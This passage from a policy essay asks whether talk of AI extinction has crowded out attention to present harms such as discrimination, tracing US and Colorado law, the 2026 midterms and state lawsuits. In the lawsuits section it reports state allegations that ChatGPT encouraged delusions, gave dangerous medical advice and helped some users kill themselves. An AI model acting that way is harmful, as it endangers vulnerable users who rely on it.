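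Kyle left bias to AI assurance work and to programmes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports sociotechnical remedies for discrimination. Britain reduced its work on bias, rather than just moving it, unless these efforts grew by as much as the institute's work on bias shrank. Checking this would require figures for spending and staff on bias across the whole department in 2024 and each year since.

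### American law since 2025

In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks, although CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the guide did not specifically mention misinformation. In December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws on AI. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), singles out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", saying it might force models to produce false results. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), the order exempts laws on child safety, but the firm expected requirements for bias testing to be among the targets.

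Party politics can explain why the administration protected children but attacked rules on discrimination. Concern about extinction cannot, since harm to children and discrimination are both present harms. The recommendations the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 have a similar pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) lists their seven headings, which include children, free speech and an "AI-ready workforce", but none specifically for discrimination or catastrophe.

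Colorado then weakened its own law. The state had passed it in May 2024, a year after the extinction statement, so talk about extinction had not prevented it. On 14 May 2026, before the law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains that the new version no longer requires developers and users to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, or users to run risk-management programmes. EPIC, a privacy group, regarded these requirements as important protections.

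The pressure for repeal came from people who wanted less regulation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links this pressure to federal efforts to override state laws and to the European Union's agreement that month to delay its own AI Act. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026) adds a federal lawsuit and industry criticism. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado laws, conceded that the original was "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). None of these pressures depended on anyone caring more about extinction than about discrimination.

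The companies' wealth and the rivalry with China would have given politicians reason not to restrain AI companies even if, as critics could argue, years of alarm had also made the companies seem too important to restrain. State AI laws have also had defenders in both parties. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing them (Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, 2025).

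### Elections, lawsuits and superintelligence

Warnings of extinction were louder in 2026 than in most earlier years, so the year offers a useful but rough test of whether they crowd out attention to present harms. Candidates in the November midterm elections mostly campaigned on harms that voters could already see. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) lists job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, but AI decided few races outside some local contests. So people worried about catastrophe could spend money on an election without pushing present harms out of the campaign. Whether candidates would have discussed discrimination more in a quieter year is unknown.

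Prosecutors have also concentrated on present harms. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and, in some cases, helped users kill themselves. OpenAI points to its protections for young users. States can bring such cases without waiting for Congress, which makes this part of the law harder for debates about superintelligence to crowd out. However, the suits address only some present harms and do not help rejected job applicants, for example.

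Proposals about superintelligence now often include present harms. Hardin's announcement of a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support lists lost work and civil liberties before extinction. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call, has also worked with Florida on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which has not passed. In a divided Congress, the bill may take little more than some hearing time away from present harms.

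In autumn 2025 California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models and, two weeks later, one on companion chatbots. Swoboda and colleagues' older examples had left open whether laws on present harms would survive once a legislature also passed one on catastrophic risks. In California they did, but one state in one year is weak evidence for a general rule.

Six large companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, under voluntary commitments that the White House calls its Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards. If auditors have to check for dangerous capabilities but not for discrimination, the companies may assign their staff accordingly. That would not necessarily show that safety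 work had crowded out work on discrimination, because the administration has opposed rules on discrimination for its own reasons and might have left out those checks anyway.

Comparing American states offers the best chance of separating these causes, because their legislatures differ in how much they have debated catastrophic AI risk. Researchers could match states by party control, wealth and the size of their technology industry, then count hearings, laws and enforcement actions on discrimination, deception and job loss before and after those debates began. Without matching by party, the comparison would mostly reflect differences in party control.
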